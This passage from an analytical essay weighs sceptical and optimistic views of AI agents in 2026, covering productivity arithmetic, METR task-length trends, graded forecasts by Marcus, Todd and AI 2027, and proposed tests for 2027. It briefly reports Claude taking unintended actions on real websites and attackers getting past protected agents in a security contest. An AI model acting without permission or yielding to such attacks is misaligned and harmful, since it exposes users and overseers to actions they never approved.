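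This is less damning than it may look. Even $100 billion a year, some of it from customers abroad, is only about 0.3% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. If agents halved the time needed for tasks that take up 5% of all working hours, they would free 2.5% of working time. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A gain that size would be very valuable but hard to distinguish from the growth in an ordinary good year.

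### Why output can lag behind ability

Checking takes time, and people have to check failures as well as successes. If a task takes H hours by hand, an agent succeeds with probability p, and writing the request and checking the result take c hours, then the expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − p) × H.

This assumes the person notices every failure and then does the whole task by hand. The table applies it to a three-hour task. The 46% is the success rate OpenAI reported in October for tasks of two to four hours.

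| Agent's success rate | Time to request and check | Expected time | Compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 4% longer |
| 46% | 1 hour | 2.6 hours | 13% shorter |
| 80% | 1 hour | 1.6 hours | 47% shorter |

An agent can therefore improve for years while saving almost nothing, and then save a lot after one more improvement. The top row may roughly describe METR's 2025 trial, where developers rejected more than half of the AI-generated code.

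In some jobs a person still has to check the work because they are liable for the result. US patent lawyers have to verify whatever they file, according to guidance the patent office issued in 2024, so a firm can't file faster than its lawyers can read. In Autor's trial, using AI didn't make junior lawyers better at reviewing applications on average. When the lawyers later reviewed an application without AI, only those with at least seven years' experience had improved. Companies can also choose to keep the checks. At Google DeepMind, a person still reviews every code change before release.

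The rest of the work can hold things up too. In another July note, METR (2026) modelled a researcher who splits time between coding and everything else. If coding used to take a share β of the time and AI makes it g times as fast, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

σ measures how well extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher who used to spend half their time coding can now code ten times as fast. If extra code is useless without more of everything else (σ = 0), total output rises by a factor of 1.8, and even unlimited coding speed could not more than double it. If code can partly replace other work (σ close to 1), output rises by a factor of 3.2, and if code can easily replace other work (σ = 2), by a factor of 5.5. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research.

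A company can get past some of these obstacles by reorganising. If a software team writes code twice as fast but still releases it once a month, customers won't notice much until the team changes its release schedule, its tests and perhaps who approves what. Reorganising takes longer than buying a subscription, and firms may reasonably wait to see which tools last.

All of this makes a lag between ability and output likely, so weak productivity figures in 2026 don't settle the dispute. People who think agents are at an early stage expect gains once companies adjust, those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect the adjustment to take decades, and those who think agents are overhyped expect companies to keep failing to adjust. All three groups predict roughly what the statistics show now, so anyone who attributes the missing gains to a lag needs to say in advance how long it will last.

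If reliability is the main obstacle, METR's data allow a rough estimate of when agents could overcome it. With Ord's constant risk of failure, an agent's 99% task length reaches any given value about six doublings after its 50% task length does. With the falling risk that Hamilton estimated for some of the best models, it takes about ten. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the lag is about two to three years. Agents that could do a day's software work half the time in late 2026 would reach 99% between late 2028 and the end of 2029. If agents became that reliable and software companies still produced no more than before, unreliability could no longer be the explanation.

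## The two cases, their forecasts and the observations that would separate them

The 2026 productivity figures fit every view of agents, so they can't settle the dispute. Forecasts with a date and a number are more useful because they can be proved wrong. People on both sides made such forecasts in 2024 and 2025, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

### Three sceptical arguments

Gary Marcus's central argument is that language models imitate without understanding. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), Marcus writes that agents reproduce the words people use when doing a task but have no concept of what it means to delete a database. If Marcus is right, an agent will do well in situations that resemble its training data but may do something absurd in others, and every extra step adds another chance of this. The question about driving across the street for new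 tyres fits this account, because models that answered the car wash question correctly still got it wrong. The proofs of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because nobody had written them before.

Marcus attributes such successes to symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters and proof checkers. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) credits these tools, rather than larger models, with much of the recent advance. In a November interview, Marcus said that companies have been wrapping their models in ordinary programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), which covers the interview, also reports that Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming agent, in March. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around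 the simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

The 98.4% figure counts lines of code, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's ability comes from the harness. The logic-formula experiment is better evidence for Marcus, since strong models almost always succeeded when they could run code and almost always failed on long formulas when they couldn't. But better models also matter. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Claude Opus 4.8 with much the same tools, though it had a larger budget. If the harness explained nearly everything, their scores should have been closer.

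Even if Marcus is right about where the gains came from, customers have little reason to care, because they buy the model and the harness together. The argument matters more for predicting future progress, because if tools produced most of the gains, progress could slow once every agent has good ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers behind the reliability study, argue that an agent can be capable of a task without doing it consistently, and that people still have to work even a consistent agent into their products, contracts and habits. This argument doesn't depend on how models work. They expect adoption to be about as slow as it was for earlier technologies. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes their forecast that the large economic and social effects will come "on the timescale of decades". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, accepts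 part of this argument although he sells AI products. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), he says that a better model doesn't instantly automate a task, because people still have to build software around the model.

In January 2026, Cal Newport proposed judging AI by what it does now instead of reacting to what people believe it might do. One of his examples was a claim, which the educator Sal Khan had passed on, that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of someone's call-centre staff. Newport questioned the source of that claim, and he had good reason to. Olson reports that Australia's Commonwealth Bank reversed a plan to cut 45 customer-service jobs after its agents led to a surge in calls.

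Newport's rule protects people from sales talk, but they have to reapply it whenever the products change. In January, the result was unfavorable to agents outside coding. A company can't use the rule to decide whether to train staff for a job that agents may do in 2028, because that decision requires a forecast.

A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others. Newport could be right about 2025 even if Marcus is wrong about the technology, and slow adoption would not prove that models lack understanding.

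### The case that agents are early

People who think agents are early rely first on the growth in task length. By February 2026, METR's task set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. The two sides disagree over whether to count every task an agent can do or only those it can be trusted with.

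Cotra also gives a reason why growth might speed up. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a year-long software project usually consists of shorter pieces. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of any size, with some dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

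Cotra's own forecasts show how hard this growth is to extrapolate. In January, she expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. After one large jump in February, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The January forecast now looks about right and the February one too high, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

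Another argument is that new models keep succeeding where older ones failed, as with clock reading, the car wash question and computer games. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish *Pokémon Red*, after about 112,000 steps spread over months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the next month Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours.

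Finally, developers can train a model on any task that a program can score, as many times as they can afford. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes an unusually bold forecast on this basis. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, it predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the 50% horizon were one working year (about 2,000 hours) and the 90% horizon one working day, the first would be 250 times the second. Both camps could cite the whole forecast as support for their view.

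All of this concerns tasks with a clear score. Showing that agents are early at most paid work also requires evidence that their skills carry over to tasks without one, and that evidence is mixed. In January, Cotra gave agents an 80% chance of being able to organise a children's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for a wedding of 100. By August she thought it unclear whether they could organise the party and considered the wedding well out of reach, because of agents' poor reliability and judgment. Progress in mathematics, however, was far ahead of her forecast.

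### A decade of agents and learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy is between the two camps because he expects agents to work eventually, but not soon. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 17 October 2025, he said the remaining problems were difficult but surmountable and that, on average, "it just feels like a decade to me". FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, quotes his answer to Patel's question about the bottlenecks: "Actually making it work." He therefore agrees with the sceptics about the forecasts for 2025 but disagrees with Marcus's view that language models are a dead end.

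Patel's own objection is that models don't learn on the job. A new employee is often not much use in the first month but improves by making mistakes, being corrected and learning how the company works. A model starts each task with the same training. It can read notes from earlier tasks, but notes are a poor substitute for practice. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* compares current models to consultants whom a company can hire only once. Each can read the previous one's files but has to stop after a limited amount of work.

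This differs from unreliability, because an agent could do 99% of its tasks correctly on its first day and still be no better on its hundredth. Patel based a testable forecast on this point. His median date for an AI that does his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and emailing people for invoices, is 2028.

Several forecasts shifted in 2026, mostly towards faster progress. The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* had moved their dates later during 2025, but according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), two of them moved back towards earlier dates in the first quarter of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar shift in LEAP, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey's experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) raised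 their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Marcus changed his emphasis more than his conclusion. In May he called Claude Code "a real advance". By October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) compared agents to cars with defective brakes. In 2025 he had complained that agents could do too little, but now he also worried about what they did without permission. Both complaints can hold because an unreliable agent does more damage when it is capable.

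Narayanan and Kapoor had less reason to change their minds, because they never predicted that models would stop improving. Their group spent 2026 studying reliability and open-ended research, where agents were still weak.

### Todd's scorecard and its rivals

The broadest review of the forecasts is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with results. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

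| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
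| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that if a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to 18.

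The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years early. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

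Todd graded his own forecasts, but he had little to gain from marking himself wrong, and anyone can check the numbers. A bigger concern is that most of the questions are about benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. "Almost everyone underestimated it" therefore applies to AI's capabilities and revenue, but not to its effect on the economy. Hanania makes the same distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, and says that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly correct, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling".

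Not everyone underestimated progress on the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the one Todd later made for the end of 2026. The survey's forecasts were also fairly close on coding and computer use, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

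Jessica Taylor came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd, finding that predictions about 2025 had mostly been too optimistic about AI. One person had predicted that a better version of Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, which Taylor marked false. Taylor collected striking public statements, which she notes tend to come from enthusiasts. Todd mostly used panels, where everyone has to answer the same question.

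The two reviews can agree even about a single forecast. Amodei's forecast for September 2025 was wrong, but a year later AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, though "most" may still be well short of 90%. Todd's rule of thumb would suggest roughly that delay.

For comparison, the investors' yearly State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A forecaster who gets half of their specific year-ahead predictions right is therefore doing about as well as a serious publication.

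### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research, and AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The group has graded the scenario twice.

It expresses the result as a pace. At a pace of 65%, an event that the scenario puts 20 months after publication, in December 2026, would happen after about 31 months (20/0.65), around November 2027.

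That 65% figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group's published timelines graph contained an error, so METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in the group's actual model.

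The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. It still found clear errors in the scenario's predictions. China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, American laboratories were less secure than the scenario assumed, and a survey showed no rise in public concern about AI. Todd notes that the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that its leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

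At 75% of the scenario's pace, what the group calls an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This is an AI that a leading laboratory would keep using for code even if the alternative were to keep its human programmers instead. Its arrival is the most important claim still open. The earlier results are little evidence either way, because a forecaster can be right about revenue and benchmarks but wrong about whether a laboratory could do without its programmers.

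The scenario described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Marcus, one of its critics, had predicted on 1 January 2025 that agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". Both forecasts were right, so the unreliability of agents in 2025 doesn't favour either side.

### The sceptics' dated predictions

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus says that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. Taylor independently marked one of the 17 as correct. The record is good, but many of the predictions were safe. Few forecasters outside the industry would have disagreed with the predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025) that human-level AI would not arrive that year, that profits from models would stay modest and that the United States would have little AI regulation.

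Marcus's riskier predictions did less well. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon do world-class mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, dated 13 November 2026, he concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, but argues that the bubble is bursting now. Nvidia's share price had fallen 29% in six months. That fall is evidence about whether investors overpaid, but little evidence about whether agents work.

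A prediction Marcus made in May 2026 is a good example of a testable forecast. He guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 15.8%. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos, Marcus was right that the score would be under 20%, but it was not under 10% as he thought possible.

His most precise forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The loser will give money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and putting mathematical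 proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one of the ten tasks at the end of 2025. The games and proofs of 2026 make at least two others look much closer. But Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two tasks, and the list includes a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, both written with little or no human help. If the judges reject those, AI has to pass all eight others for Brundage to win. Marcus could therefore win even if agents have become excellent at most office work.

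Another sceptic, Lunt (2025), predicts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that AI won't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. Lunt makes this testable by rejecting a claim from *AI 2027* that by July 2027 a team will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month. Lunt also predicts that models will still "make basic mistakes a 5-year-old would never make". Nobody can score that prediction fairly, because one bad answer among a billion would make it true.

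Optimists make vague forecasts just as often. Sam Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which would have been true whatever happened. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this mostly false but found it hard to judge, since AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* needed a more precise definition to estimate the odds, which it put at about 6%.

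### Why the same result persuades both sides

When METR publishes a longer time horizon, one side takes it as proof of rapid progress and the other as proof of how little METR measures, and this can happen even when both sides are careful.

The two sides often have different tasks in mind. Levie says that coding suits agents perfectly and that other office work is "10 times messier". According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's longer tasks in 2025 averaged 3.2 on its 16-point scale of messiness and none was above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks on METR's chart resemble a programmer's ordinary week, but almost none would be familiar to an office manager.

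They also disagree about whether to look at the average or the worst case. Marcus cites a security contest in which attackers got past even the best-protected agent 1.45% of the time. That is a success rate of more than 98%. But an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, 100 of them have a

1 − 0.9855¹⁰⁰ ≈ 77%

chance of working at least once. For Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, this is a general problem with scores. An autopilot is useless until it handles the last fraction of a percent, whereas an AI that made scientific breakthroughs in 5% of attempts would change the world.

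Growth in the 50% horizon looks explosive when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the best horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Lewis observes that this increase, in hours, was larger than all the progress before it. It was also only a little more than one doubling, after roughly 13 since GPT-2, which could manage tasks of about two seconds in 2019. Lewis thinks neither scale is the true one.

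Marcus objects to extrapolating any such curve, which he calls the trillion-pound baby fallacy. A baby may double in weight in its first four months, and if an eight-pound baby kept that up, it would pass a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. Task length will also stop doubling eventually, but the comparison doesn't show when, because nobody knows what limit for agents corresponds to a person's adult weight.

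People on both sides stand to gain money or reputation from being believed, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make the claims false. Companies that sell agents need customers and investors, and Todd found that company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic. Marcus told his interviewer that companies hide their use of ordinary programming partly because a simple story raises more money. But Marcus sells books and newsletter subscriptions, and argues that investors should put more money into the neurosymbolic approach he favours. Forecasters who build a reputation on early dates also have that reputation to protect.

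Lastly, people redefine intelligence after each success. Hanania writes that people have a long record of saying AI would never do things that it later did. A sceptic can respond to a proof by crediting the proof checker. Optimists also change definitions, but in the other direction. Marcus complained in his 2025 list that people weaken the definition of human-level AI until current systems almost meet it, and Taylor now finds the term too vague to be much use in forecasts. Both sides can avoid this by agreeing on the test beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did.

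### Six tests for the end of 2027

The table lists measurements whose results would differ depending on whether agents are early or the sceptics are right. A result in the "early" column would count against the sceptics named in that row, one in the "sceptical" column would count against the view that agents are early, and anything in between would leave the question open. The thresholds are the author's proposals, except the one for learning on the job, which comes from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

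| Measure | "Early" view, by the end of 2027 | Sceptical view, by the end of 2027 | Whose argument it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task at 95% and at 99% success | At least 2 hours and 8 minutes | Under 30 minutes and under 2 minutes | Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Work without quick feedback: freelance projects passed on the Remote Labor Index | 50% or more | Under 25% | Marcus |
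| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which a person had to step in | Under 20% | Over 40% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Newly written easy questions, on the type that models do worst at | At least 90% right | Under 70% right | Marcus |
| Agents' work that software companies release without a person reviewing it | 20% or more | Under 5% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with the same model | Halved | Hardly changed | Patel |

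The thresholds for task length come from extending the current trend. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 350 hours by the end of 2027. Ord's half-life model would then put the 95% length at 26 hours and the 99% length at five. A logistic curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 would put them at a little over two hours and about eight minutes. The table uses the lower pair, so an agent that misses those thresholds would fall short of even the cautious version of the trend. Testers would have to measure these lengths directly, which takes 59 independent passes in a row for the 95% length and 299 for the 99% length.

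Some of the other measures are easy to distort. More than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI needed help, but that share would fall if researchers delegated easier work. Agents should therefore get the same kinds of task at the start and end of the period. Testers should also report failures, because tasks an agent abandons don't count as needing help. The easy questions must be written after the model's release and be ones that at least 95% of people answer correctly. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time on questions like the one about tyres, so 90% would be a large improvement.

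A company can stop reviewing work out of impatience, so unreviewed work should count only if serious errors are also no more common in it than in work that people have checked.

If agents reach the "early" thresholds for task length, interventions and easy questions but companies still review nearly everything, that mixed result would be strong evidence against Marcus and would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow adoption. If agents instead reach the thresholds for software but stay under 25% on freelance projects, training on checkable tasks will not have carried over to other work, and the forecasts based on METR's chart would apply to a much smaller part of the economy than many of their readers assume. Patel's date for the taxes is 2028, so an agent that learns nothing on the job in 2027 would not show whether he is right about when that will change.
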